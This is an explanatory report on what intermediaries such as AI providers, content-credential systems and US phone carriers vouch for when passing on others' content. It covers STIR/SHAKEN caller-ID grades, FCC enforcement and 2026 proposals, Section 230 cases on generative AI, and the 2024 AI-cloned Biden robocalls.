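# What intermediaries owe when they vouch for content made with other people's AI

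## What it means to vouch for someone else's content

An intermediary is a company that passes something from one party to another, such as a phone call, a payment, a photograph or AI-written text. Many intermediaries also tell the recipient something about the sender or the item. A US phone carrier attaches a grade to a call, and a camera maker builds in a secret key that signs each picture. When a bank opens an account, other banks treat the holder as someone whose papers the first bank has looked at. Vouching means making a statement like these, by signature, label, badge or granted access, that others rely on when they cannot check for themselves. The relying party is whoever acts on the statement, such as the person called, the viewer of the photograph or the receiving bank. An attestation is a formal, recorded statement of what the intermediary knows, like the carrier's grade.

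An intermediary makes a false attestation when it claims more than it knew or had checked, whether intentionally or carelessly, regardless of whether the claim turns out to be true. For example, a carrier that gives its top grade to a caller it never looked into has made a false attestation, even if the caller is a dentist's office confirming an appointment.

Companies that sell access to AI models or host model files seldom sign statements about their customers. But a company still lends some of its credibility to a customer who has an account with it, or to an image that carries its "made with AI" label. Phone carriers and banks have for years faced a similar question of what they owe strangers who rely on that credibility.

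### Four things an intermediary may assert

Arguments about what an intermediary owes often go wrong because the two sides have different statements in mind. There are four to keep apart:

- identity: who the customer is;
- right of use: whether the customer may use a particular name or number, such as a web domain or a phone number;
- origin: where a file came from and what people have done to it since, also known as its provenance;
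- content: whether the material is lawful or true.

A hypothetical shop, Harrow Lamps, sells a plastic desk lamp on an online marketplace. The owner has no photographer, so she types "brass desk lamp on an oak table, morning light" into a photo app and posts the resulting picture beside the price. The marketplace has seen her passport and the company's registration papers, so its "verified business" badge is accurate. It has also called the shop's listed phone number and confirmed that she controls it. The picture file carries a signed record that an AI system produced it, which is accurate too. But buyers can't learn from either the badge or the record that the lamp isn't brass.

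Every intermediary told the truth, and the buyer still got the wrong lamp. The owner's identity, the picture's origin and whether the picture matches the lamp are separate facts. If the owner had used a stolen passport, the badge would be wrong, but the record of the picture's origin would still be accurate. If she had borrowed a competitor's brass lamp and photographed it with a camera that signs its pictures, the record would correctly show a real photograph, but the buyer would still get the wrong lamp. If her lamp really were brass, the AI picture could be a fair advertisement, with the same AI record attached.

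The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the technical standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true, and that the core standard does not cover the identity of the people or organisations behind a file, though extensions can.

The four assertions also take different amounts of work to check. An intermediary can establish identity when a customer signs up and recheck it occasionally. It can test control of a phone number with one call. Software can write an origin record when it makes a file, with almost no extra work. Content takes the most work because somebody has to examine every item. Even that often isn't enough, because the picture doesn't show the fact that matters, such as what the lamp is made of. This is probably why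 intermediaries so readily vouch for the first three, and why relying parties so often assume that they have vouched for the content as well.

### Who handles AI content, and what each can see

More businesses helped produce the lamp picture than the buyer would guess. The model developer trains the model but may not run it. An API provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send the model requests. A reseller buys this access and sells it on, and an app builder adds the screens and buttons that people use.

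Developers distribute other models as files. Model hosts include weights hosts, which let developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) for others to download, and inference hosts, which run published models for users who would rather not run them themselves.

| Who | What it can observe | What it ordinarily cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its training data and the model's behaviour in its own tests | What others do with the model on their own machines |
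| API provider | The paying account, each request and each output, so far as it keeps logs | The person behind a reseller's or an app's account; where the output ends up |
| Reseller | Its own customers and their bills, and the requests if they pass through its servers | How its customers' users behave elsewhere |
| App builder | Its users, what they type and what comes back | How the developer trained the model |
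| Weights host | The uploader's account, the files, the description, the number of downloads | Any prompt or output after the download |
| Inference host | Requests and outputs, and the accounts that send them | How the publisher trained or altered the model |
| Platform | The posting account, the file, any record still attached to it, complaints | The prompt, and often which model made the file |
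| Viewer | The picture and whatever labels the platform shows | Nearly everything else |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a general pattern in which each party can see and control only what it directly manages. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies also keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for reasons of confidentiality, and some risks arise only from the way several companies' products interact, so they may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. That paper would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, since the companies themselves hold most of the evidence about what they knew.

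The rows of the table also don't always correspond to separate companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives OpenAI as an example of a firm that is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. If the lamp seller makes her picture in such a company's own chatbot, one firm sees the account, the prompt and the image together. If she uses an app whose builder bought access through a reseller, the API provider sees a request about a brass lamp among many others on the reseller's account. The reseller is then the API provider's upstream provider, meaning the company that directly sends it traffic or customers. In both cases, only the seller knows that the lamp is plastic until a buyer complains, and the complaint goes to the platform.

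### Signatures, certificates and revocation

Caller-ID grades on US phone networks and content credentials both rely on digital signatures and certificates. Readers can follow how these work without the mathematics.

A signer's software creates a matching pair of keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the software first computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file at all. It then uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the fingerprint and use the public key to test whether the signature fits. If it fits, someone who held the private key signed exactly this file, but the test doesn't show who that person was.

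A certificate fills that gap. It is a digital document, issued by a certification authority, that ties a signing key to a named holder. NIST (1997), the US standards agency, gave the example of a company buyer who wants to order widgets electronically. The buyer creates a key pair and shows photo ID to a registrar, who vouches for the buyer to the certification authority, which issues the certificate. When the buyer signs an order, the vendor fetches the certificate, checks that the authority has not cancelled it, and verifies the signature. Neither the vendor nor the certification authority needs to meet the buyer, because both rely on the registrar's check of the photo ID.

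In the textbook *Computer Security and the Internet*, van Oorschot (2021) writes that a certificate authority vouches for the link between a name and a key, "not for the character or integrity" of the holder. Before issuing a certificate, the authority should make the applicant prove possession of the private key and control of the domain, email address or phone number in question. For higher-quality certificates, it should also confirm the applicant's real-world name. In the terms used above, the basic certificate asserts right of use, and the higher-quality one also asserts identity.

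Software that checks certificates also needs a trust list, which names the certification authorities whose certificates it accepts. Browser and operating-system makers ship this list. An authority on the list can certify another authority, which certifies the website or device, and the software follows this chain back to the listed authority. Whoever keeps the list is therefore also vouching for the authorities on it.

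The remedy for a leaked private key is revocation, which means cancelling a certificate, token or account so that its holder can no longer vouch or be vouched for. An authority can publish a list of cancelled certificates every week or so, run a server that answers queries in real time, or issue certificates that last only a few days. None of these methods works instantly. As Van Oorschot describes, after a thief obtains the key, someone has to notice and report it, the authority has to process the report, cancel the certificate and publish the cancellation, and the relying party's software has to receive the update. Until then, the thief's signatures pass every test. They may pass for longer if an attacker can block the query, because some software accepts a certificate when it gets no answer.

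People have long wanted website certificates to vouch for more than they do. When Let's Encrypt, a certification authority, was starting out, many asked how it would keep certificates away from sites that steal passwords. Aas (2015) replied for it in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that an authority has no ongoing view of what sites publish, that pages change much faster than certificates, and that attackers refused by one authority can go to a laxer one. Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites, because many people were uncomfortable with dropping such checks altogether, but it had stopped by January 2019. Part of Aas's argument applies to AI. Bad actors refused by one AI company can also try another, and a company that hosts model weights cannot see what people do with the files. An API provider is in a different position because every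 request and output passes through its servers.

### Who pays when the statement is false

Van Oorschot asks students from whom they would seek legal relief if something went wrong in a long chain of trust. Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if the injured person shows that the company did wrong, for example by failing to take reasonable care or by making a statement it knew to be false. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. A safe harbour excuses a company that might otherwise be liable, as long as it meets stated conditions, such as removing material after a complaint. A company that vouches for content would therefore pay for careless checks under fault-based liability, for every false statement under strict liability, and only if it skipped a required step under a safe harbour.

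In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Act is often the first statute to consider when harm arises from other people's content online. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, but it doesn't protect the service for content it helped to make. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this test with a housing-discrimination suit against Roommates.com. The site was protected for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools that filtered listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

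Courts have not settled how this applies to AI output. One side argues that the program composes the text, sometimes with claims that appear nowhere in its training data, so the company behind it is the creator. The other side answers that the program produces nothing until a user prompts it and builds its answers from other people's material, rather like a search engine. In *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF would protect a company when its tool merely aggregates existing information, but not when the tool fabricates something harmful. EFF concedes that there is a large grey area between the two.

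The rulings so far are early. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers two suits over fraudulent investment ads on Facebook, which Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided on 24 March 2026. He refused to apply Section 230 at that stage in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's own AI tool had generated some of the ads' text and images, but applied it in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost in June anyway, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims.

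Some defendants have not raised Section 230 at all. In July 2026 a Delaware court let Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, go ahead with a defamation suit over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes in the output of Google's AI products. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists Google's three grounds for dismissal as damages, publication and actual malice (the fault standard for public figures, which requires knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth), but not Section 230. Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not invoked it either in a case that Fortune (2025) covered, and a commentator there took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence. That may be right, but defendants drop arguments for many reasons, and courts set no precedent on a defence that nobody raises.

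In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still called the matter an issue of first impression, one that courts have not yet decided (*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, 2026). Meta and Google ran their own models in their own products. An inference host that runs someone else's model has even less legal guidance, as does an API provider when a user of a customer's app posts the picture.

The law is clearer about an intermediary's own statements. Section 230 covers information from someone else, but what a company tells the public about its own checks is its own speech. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had allegedly promised to unmask harassers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect it from claims that it misrepresented its practices (MediaPost, *Cyberbullying Victims Can Sue Messaging App For False Ad Claims, Court Says*). The promise must be definite, however.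 The *Bouck* plaintiffs also argued that Meta's terms of service, which forbid scam ads, were a binding commitment by Meta. Seeborg read the terms as a duty on users and found that Meta had never promised to take concrete steps of its own.

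## Caller-ID attestation on US phone networks

When a US phone carrier puts a customer's call onto the network, it usually signs a statement about that customer. Other carriers use the statement to help decide whether to block the call, label it as spam or let it through. Carriers do this because callers can easily falsify caller ID. Scammers "spoof" it by sending somebody else's number, so that the person they call thinks, for example, that their bank is calling. Some spoofing is lawful, as when a business shows its main number on calls from every desk. In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to make carriers authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks by the end of June 2021.

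US phone networks attest caller ID using a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, named after two sets of standards. STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) came from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. SHAKEN (Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs) came from ATIS, a telecoms standards body, working with an industry group called the SIP Forum. Much of the public evidence on how well the framework works is in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules released in May.

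### What travels with a call

Suppose the owner of Harrow Lamps rings a buyer about a late delivery.

1. Her carrier considers what it knows about her and about the number she is showing, and picks a grade: A, B or C.
2. The carrier's software writes a short token, called a PASSporT, containing the calling number, the carrier's name and the grade. It signs the token with the carrier's private key.
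3. The software puts the token into the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the matching public key.
4. Any carriers in the middle pass the message on.
5. The buyer's carrier fetches the public key, tests the signature and feeds the result into its software for blocking and labelling calls.

The token identifies her carrier but not her, so the buyer's carrier learns that another company claims to know the caller. Her carrier may hire a specialist to do the signing, but it must choose the grade itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate.

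The token can travel only over internet-protocol (IP) networks. If an intermediate carrier still uses older switching equipment, the token is lost and the call arrives without a grade. The FCC is concerned that some carriers route calls over old networks on purpose. Rural carriers have told the commission that they support replacing the equipment but should not have to pay a disproportionate share of the cost, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

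### What the three grades claim

A carrier may give an A grade, or "full" attestation, if it meets three criteria:

- it is responsible for putting the call onto the IP network;
- it has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify them;
- it has established a verified association between the customer and the number they are showing.

A carrier that meets the first two criteria but not the third may give a B. It must give a C when it has no relationship with the caller, as when it is a gateway bringing in calls from abroad. The standards also allow a C when the carrier can't meet the criteria for an A or a B.

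A carrier that gives a call an A grade vouches for the caller's identity and right to use the number. A B grade covers only identity, and a C does little more than mark where the call entered the network. No grade covers the content of the call, so a carrier can accurately give an A to a fraudster who shows real papers and rents a number in his own name.

The third criterion is looser than it sounds, because under the ATIS standard "it is up to service provider policy to decide" what counts as a legitimate right to a number. The designers expected reputation to keep carriers honest: each carrier's signatures would build up a record, and carriers receiving calls would treat signers with bad records more harshly. The FCC now believes that some carriers read the standard's wording too broadly. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that originating carriers do not currently verify a caller's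 legal right to the number before giving a call an A-level attestation.

### Who may sign

A carrier needs a certificate before it can sign calls, and three kinds of organisation control who gets one. The Governance Authority, which grew out of the telecoms industry, sets the policies. It selects the Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, which applies those policies and approves the certification authorities. The Policy Administrator's list of approved authorities is the system's trust list. The certification authorities, of which there were 11 in April 2026, issue the certificates.

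A carrier must hold a service provider code token (SPC token) from the Policy Administrator before a certification authority will issue it certificates. The SPC token is separate from the token that travels with a call. The carrier keeps it and presents it again each time its certificates expire, so revoking it should eventually stop the carrier from signing calls.

An applicant for an SPC token needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's public register of carriers and their plans against illegal calls. In NIST's widget-buyer example, a registrar checked the buyer's photo ID before anybody issued a certificate. Here the filings replace that check, and the FCC points out that no step evaluates whether the applicant is a legitimate company. The Governance Authority has not published a policy for selecting certification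 authorities, and it has no conflict-of-interest rule for a certification authority that is a phone carrier or shares an owner with the carriers it certifies.

### The knowledge gap

Even a careful carrier often lacks the information it needs to give a call an A. Suppose Harrow Lamps got its number from one company and now makes its calls through another. The second company knows the owner, but it didn't assign the number and has no record of its own linking the number to her. The FCC calls this a knowledge gap, and the call should normally get a B. The gap also arises when she buys service through one or more resellers, because the carrier that signs the call knows a reseller but not Harrow Lamps. Both problems can affect the same call.

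The easy alternative to verifying a customer's right to a phone number is to have the customer promise to use only numbers it has a right to. Lingo Telecom relied on such a promise when it gave A-level attestations to the fake Biden robocalls of January 2024. Under the FCC's May proposal, a general promise would no longer be enough.

Delegate certificates would let the signing carrier check a caller's right to use a number. The company that assigned the number issues the holder a certificate showing that right. The holder presents it to whichever carrier places the call, and that carrier checks the signatures back to the company that assigned the number. The FCC proposes to accept this method from calling companies that place their customers' calls through another carrier, and asks whether ordinary businesses should be able to use it too. If they could, Harrow Lamps could switch carriers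 and still qualify for an A-level attestation.

This would only partly close the gap. Signing carriers would have to accept the certificates, and the FCC declined in 2024 to require this because it had too little evidence on costs and benefits. A certificate would also be only as reliable as the assigning company's records. But it would link that company to the call, and the FCC has asked whether this could make number suppliers accountable for illegal calls from numbers they assign.

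For resold service, the FCC would have the company that deals directly with the end user choose the attestation grade. That company knows the caller best and is also the one the caller pays.

Other tools are further off. ATIS has described a central database of who holds which number, and engineers are developing VESPER, a standard that extends delegate certificates by having somebody vet the holder first. The FCC also asks whether a signed agreement should count if it lists the specific numbers a customer will use.

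Low grades can also hurt honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for Deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C and that other carriers might then block them or mark them as spam.

### How often the grades are false

Nearly every figure on false attestation comes from comments and letters to the FCC. Numeracle, TransUnion and Transaction Network Services (TNS) sell services that help identify callers or analyse calls, so they gain if the FCC demands more checking. TransNexus, whose data TransUnion quoted, sells software for signing calls. The American Bankers Association represents banks, whose numbers scammers imitate. The FCC collected their figures in its May proposal.

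| Figure | Supplied by | Calls counted | Is an A on such a call necessarily wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.4% graded A | Numeracle | Robocall traffic from the most prolific robocall signers | No, since many robocalls are lawful |
| 89.4% graded A | TransUnion, from TransNexus data | Calls from the ten providers ranked as the most prolific sources of robocalls | No, for the same reason |
| 48% graded A | Numeracle | Illegal calls | No, since a caller can break the law from a number of its own |
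| More than half graded A or B | American Bankers Association | 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | Yes for an A; a B makes no claim about the number |
| About 8% graded A at certain top-tier carriers, 57% at others | TNS | Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | Yes, since nobody has a right to an invalid number |

The two highest figures are the weakest evidence. A pharmacy's prescription reminders are robocalls, and its carrier may be right to give them an A. The 93.4% does show that robocalls can be sent in bulk with an A grade. The 48% has a similar weakness, because a telemarketer who calls people without the legally required consent may still have the right to use the number.

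The bankers' study is more relevant because every call in it used a stolen number, but it combines A and B grades. A B on a spoofed call may be accurate, since the carrier is claiming only to know its customer. The share of plainly false grades in the study could therefore be anywhere up to the combined figure.

TNS has the best test of the five because the Governance Authority's guidance lists an A grade on an invalid number as an example of improper attestation, so individual cases are hard to dispute. The gap between 8% and 57% also suggests that smaller carriers check much less, although TNS used internal data and did not specify which "certain top tier carriers" it counted.

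None of these figures is the probability that a call with an A is spoofed, which is what a relying party would most like to know. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 calls are spoofed, and carriers give an A to 10 of those 20 and to 700 of the 980 honest ones. Of the 710 calls with an A, 10 are spoofed, or 1.4%, compared with 2% of all calls. A call with an A is therefore slightly less likely to be spoofed, even though half the spoofed calls got the top grade, but the difference is too small to act on. The result for real traffic could be better or worse, because nobody in the FCC's record reports how many honest calls get an A.

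The figures may also miss many careless attestations, because studies of spoofed or invalid numbers don't count cases where a provider gave an A-level attestation without checking and the caller was using their own number.

There is little dispute that carriers grade some calls improperly. The Governance Authority, which has an interest in defending its system, acknowledged improper grades in its 2024 report and wrote that its board had always expected some carriers to sign calls incorrectly, by accident or perhaps on purpose. Trade associations for mobile, cable and traditional phone companies have also complained about the problem. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive, David Frankel, regularly sends the FCC data on illegal calls, gave the agency evidence that some carriers may deliberately choose a lower grade than a call deserves so that it attracts less scrutiny.

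### Why carriers take bad traffic

A carrier earns money on the calls it carries, including fraudulent ones. Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers earn according to "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". ZipDX wrote that some SPC token holders take any customer who pays the bill. The person who loses money to a scam call is usually another carrier's customer, so the carrier that vouched for the scammer doesn't have to pay a refund or risk losing a subscriber. Calling scams cost their victims an estimated $850 million a year, according to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* on customer checks (April 2026).

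Carriers further along the route have much the same incentive. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, told the FCC that a provider called SK Teleco kept sending scam calls through other carriers' networks. Investigators had traced many of the calls, so those carriers had repeatedly heard about SK Teleco's role, but they kept accepting its traffic.

Of the illegal calls ZipDX analysed, 25 carriers accounted for 80% and 45 for 90%. This concentration should make the rules easier to enforce than if thousands of carriers each sent a little illegal traffic. The data come from one company's sample, and a carrier that appears in it may be passing on somebody else's calls. Still, they suggest that the other carriers could identify the worst sources if they had a reason to look.

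Cutting off a bad carrier doesn't always keep it off the network. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, complained to the FCC that sanctioned companies reappear under new names. The Industry Traceback Group, which investigates suspicious calls for the phone industry, has found groups of providers that seem to be one business operating under several identities.

### What happens to carriers that break the rules

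The Governance Authority can revoke a carrier's SPC token for misuse. It told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had permanently revoked tokens only from carriers that had not paid their fees or had not supplied the revenue data used to calculate those fees. It has also revoked tokens after the FCC took action against a carrier. When it received complaints about improper grades, it contacted some of the carriers. Some fixed the problem in time to avoid revocation, and others got their tokens back after fixing it.

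The FCC thinks the authority relies too much on formal complaints and may be too forgiving. As far as the commission knows, the authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority, although FCC staff have anecdotal evidence that some certification authorities issue a disproportionate number of the certificates used to give calls improper grades. No carrier has ever appealed a revocation to the FCC, but there have been few revocations to appeal. Revocation doesn't always take effect immediately. The Industry Traceback Group found a small number of providers still signing calls after losing their certificates.

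The FCC's main enforcement tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database. Carriers may accept calls directly only from companies listed in it, so a company that the FCC removes loses direct access to the US network. The database holds more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), and each filer must describe its plan against illegal calls and certify the filing under penalty of perjury. In February 2026, the FCC reminded mobile companies that resell another network's service that they must file too (FCC, 2026).

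Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reported that the FCC had removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025. The FCC had given 2,411 providers until the end of 2024 to fix deficient filings. In the summer of 2025 it removed 185 companies and, three weeks later, another 1,203, according to the law firm Roth Jackson's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Removes an Additional 1,203 Non-Compliant Voice Service Providers*. The FCC (2026) attributed these removals, which make up nearly all of the total, to deficiencies in the companies' filings. Some of the companies may have been shells for fraud, and others may have stopped trading or forgotten to update a form. TCPAWorld's *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (2026) describes another 14 that the FCC removed after they failed to correct their filings.

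Fewer removals result from traceback, but these have more to do with actual calls. The Industry Traceback Group starts with a suspicious call and asks the carrier that delivered it where it came from, then asks the next carrier back, and so on until it reaches the source. If a carrier doesn't answer, the group may be unable to trace the call further. Every carrier must answer within 24 hours and must commit to doing so in its database filing.

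On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight providers for ignoring these requests and gave other carriers two days to stop taking their calls. One of the eight, Advantage Investors, had failed to answer requests since late February 2024. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force, a group of state attorneys general, warned the company in August 2025 (*State AG Task Force NOTICE Letter to Advantage Investors*, 2025). The FCC sent its own notice on 29 September 2025, with 14 days to respond, and on 27 August 2026 it gave Advantage and eight other companies a final 14 days (FCC, 2026). Other carriers could keep taking the company's calls for the about 32 months between the first unanswered requests and the cut-off.

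The August order also lists when each company registered. Three of them, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, filed on the same day in April 2024 and have consecutive file numbers. That alone doesn't prove they are connected, but a carrier that compared its suppliers' records would have noticed the pattern and could have asked about it.

The FCC can also order other carriers to block a company's traffic. In March 2026 it issued such an order against a provider called Belthrough and also removed it from the database, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). Carriers immediately downstream had 30 days to block Belthrough's calls under the order, but only two business days under the removal. In October the commission banned Mexico IP Phone for using methods that D'Attaray called deceptive and illegal in *FCC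 Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (2026).

The mass removals and the November cut-off punished carriers for bad filings and for failing to respond, not for false grades. The Lingo case is the most prominent exception. A carrier that files its forms, pays its fees and answers traceback requests can probably keep giving undeserved A grades for some time.

### What the FCC proposed in 2025 and 2026

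In October 2025 the FCC proposed barring carriers from showing any sign of an A grade on people's phones unless they also show the caller's verified name. This would make up for the lack of a name in the token. But TNS and others objected that a name adds little if the A grade is unreliable. The 2026 proposals address the checks behind the grade.

Carriers already have to know their customers, but the FCC has never set out the steps. In April it asked whether they should collect at least a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and alternate phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also state what they want the service for and give the IP address their calls will come from. These checks are modeled on the ones US banks make when someone opens an account. The FCC also proposed setting penalties per call, so that fines would grow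 with traffic, as the carrier's revenue does.

The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group for internet-based phone companies, asked the FCC to let carriers rely on checks that another company had already made. The FCC refused for now, saying that this could create a loophole and be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves.

**Upstream-provider checks (May).** Each carrier would have to investigate the companies that send it traffic. At present it must take reasonable steps against those that send a "high volume" of illegal calls, and the proposal would drop that threshold. The FCC sets out five duties:

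- Collect information, including the names of everyone who owns 10% or more, copies of the leaders' identity documents, and a physical address that isn't a mailbox or virtual office.
- Review the company's record with regulators, including its database filing and any enforcement actions.
- Verify what it has supplied, by speaking to at least one of its leaders and looking for warning signs such as stock photographs of supposed staff or payment in cryptocurrency.
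- Monitor its calls for suspicious patterns and improper grades.
- Refuse or end service if there is an objectively reasonable basis for thinking that the company is not genuine or is likely to send illegal calls.

A carrier that cuts off a supplier on reasonable grounds would have a safe harbour from liability under the FCC's rules. The FCC asks whether carriers that don't act should be held responsible if they knew or should have known about illegal calls, which would be a form of fault-based liability. Any fine would go to the government, not to the person who lost money.

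The same May document would write the criteria for A, B and C grades into the FCC's rules. A carrier would have to complete its customer or upstream checks before claiming to know the customer, which both A and B require. The FCC would also ban wilfully grading too high or too low, and ban selling grades, for example by telling a customer that it must buy another product to get an A. The FCC asked whether anyone had evidence of such sales. The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants for SPC tokens the same way carriers vet their suppliers, take information directly from the traceback group, and report to the FCC every quarter.

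**Database (July).** The FCC proposed tighter filing rules for the Robocall Mitigation Database and new ways to keep removed companies from coming back.

In the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (September 2026), staff suggested publishing ratings of how well phone companies protect people from robocalls. Possible measures include whether a company signs its calls, how it responds to traceback requests, how many complaints it attracts and how often it blocks legitimate calls by mistake. The ratings would cover only companies with retail customers, not those that only carry calls for other carriers. They might help people choose a company that blocks more scams, but they would put less pressure on the companies that let scams onto the network, because the people who receive the calls didn't choose those companies.

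### What has become final

On 20 May 2026, the FCC adopted a notice asking for comments on proposed rules. Some headlines described it as new rules, an understandable mistake given the word "adopt", but the FCC (2026) headed its press release "FCC Proposes". In late November 2026 there was still no sign of a final order on customer checks, upstream checks or grades. That month, 49 attorneys general were still sending the FCC suggestions on the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. Under the FCC's timetable, the upstream checks would take effect at least 12 months after publication of a final order, so even an order published at the end of 2026 would not bind anyone until the end of 2027. Carriers would then have another six months to review their existing suppliers.

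The FCC has finished some work on a related problem, who can get phone numbers directly instead of through another carrier. In December 2025 it ordered all internet-calling providers with this access to certify and disclose information about robocall compliance, public safety and national security, which it had previously required only of newer applicants. It adopted further rules on 19 November 2026. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes them as new security certifications for both new and existing holders. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) describes the vote as a ban on direct access for several Chinese telecom firms. These rules may keep some bad companies away from US numbers, but they don't change what a carrier must check before it gives a call an A-level attestation.

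### Privacy and the burden on small carriers

The April proposal would reach almost everybody with a phone. The US has about 471 million retail phone connections, and the FCC is considering requiring an identification number from each new or renewing customer, perhaps including people who buy prepaid SIM cards in shops. The commission asked what privacy concerns this raises and how to reduce them. One concern is that every carrier would hold identity data worth stealing. Another is that ordinary customers would have to hand over their own details, while a determined scammer could use somebody else's.

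The May proposal involves far fewer people but more sensitive documents. Carriers would keep copies of owners' identity documents, along with bank details, for at least four years, so if a company sent traffic to ten carriers, each would hold its own set. The FCC asked what safeguards the data would need and whether it should change its privacy rules so that carriers can share what they learn. The proposal would also let carriers hire outside firms to do the checks, which might reduce the number of copies but would concentrate them.

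Small carriers worry about cost. WISPA, an association of mostly small internet providers, wrote to the FCC about the customer checks in April, and the commission asked how to reduce the burden, perhaps by requiring more only of high-volume callers. The FCC argues that responsible carriers already do most of the upstream checks, and that carriers with no upstream providers would have nothing to check. It has also suggested exempting carriers from some of the checks when the Governance Authority has already vetted the upstream provider, possibly for small carriers only.

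A small carrier could also suffer when it is the one being checked. A large carrier might use the new duty as an excuse to drop a smaller rival with five business days' notice, which is little time for a small company to prove that it is honest. The "objectively reasonable" test is meant to prevent this, but the FCC expects carriers to settle such disputes between themselves and has only asked whether to provide a way to appeal.

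The upstream checks look easier to justify than the customer checks. The database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026, compared with those 471 million connections, and the ZipDX figures suggest that a few dozen carriers handle most of the illegal traffic. The attorneys general have also taken an interest in the upstream rules, and Maryland's publicly urged the FCC to strengthen them (Office of the Attorney General of Maryland's *Attorney General Brown Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’*). Identity checks on high-volume callers would probably catch much of what remains. The case for demanding an identification number from someone buying one prepaid phone is much weaker, since few people can run a mass robocall campaign from a single handset.

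## The fake Biden robocalls of January 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Biden had not recorded it, and the caller ID showed the mobile number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the calls. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of the calls onto the network, gave them an A grade, vouching that the caller had the right to use that number.

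### How the calls were made

The account in the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) draws largely on emails, texts and answers to subpoenas. On the Friday before the calls, Steve Kramer, a longtime political consultant, asked Voice Broadcasting Corp., which plays recorded messages to lists of people, to run a robocall on Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician sent back two versions of the recording 76 minutes later, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The magician reportedly used software from Eleven Labs, an AI voice company. The FCC based this finding on an analysis by Pindrop, a voice-security firm, and an NBC News report.

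Kramer wanted a New Hampshire phone number, because people answer local calls more readily, and he wanted one that belonged to somebody in the campaign to write in Biden's name. He found one in the election filings of a political committee, which listed the former party chair as treasurer. He then sent Voice Broadcasting the recording, the voter list, the calling hours and the number. With his permission, the company added a closing instruction to call the same number to opt out of further calls.

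Voice Broadcasting sent the calls using equipment belonging to Life Corp., a company under the same ownership and control. By 7:12 that evening it had placed 9,581 calls, of which Lingo originated 3,978. The treasurer heard from the first puzzled voter at about 6:17 and reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

| Link | What it knew | What it could cheaply have checked | What it asserted |
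|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer | The whole scheme | Not applicable | That Biden was speaking and that the call came from the treasurer's number |
| The magician | The script, the voice to copy and the buyer; not the plan for using it, according to Kramer | Whether Biden had agreed | Nothing to the voters |
| Eleven Labs | Not established; a company that runs such a tool ordinarily receives the text and produces the audio | Whether the user had permission to copy the voice | Nothing to the voters |
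| Voice Broadcasting | The client, the recording, the voter list and the number | What the recording said, by playing it; whose number it was, by ringing it | That voters could opt out by calling the number |
| Life | That its sister company was using its lines | The same two things, through its sister company | To Lingo in 2021, that it had a verified link to the numbers on its calls |
| Lingo | Life, a customer of 16 years | Whether it had assigned the number itself, from its own records | That its customer had a right to the number |

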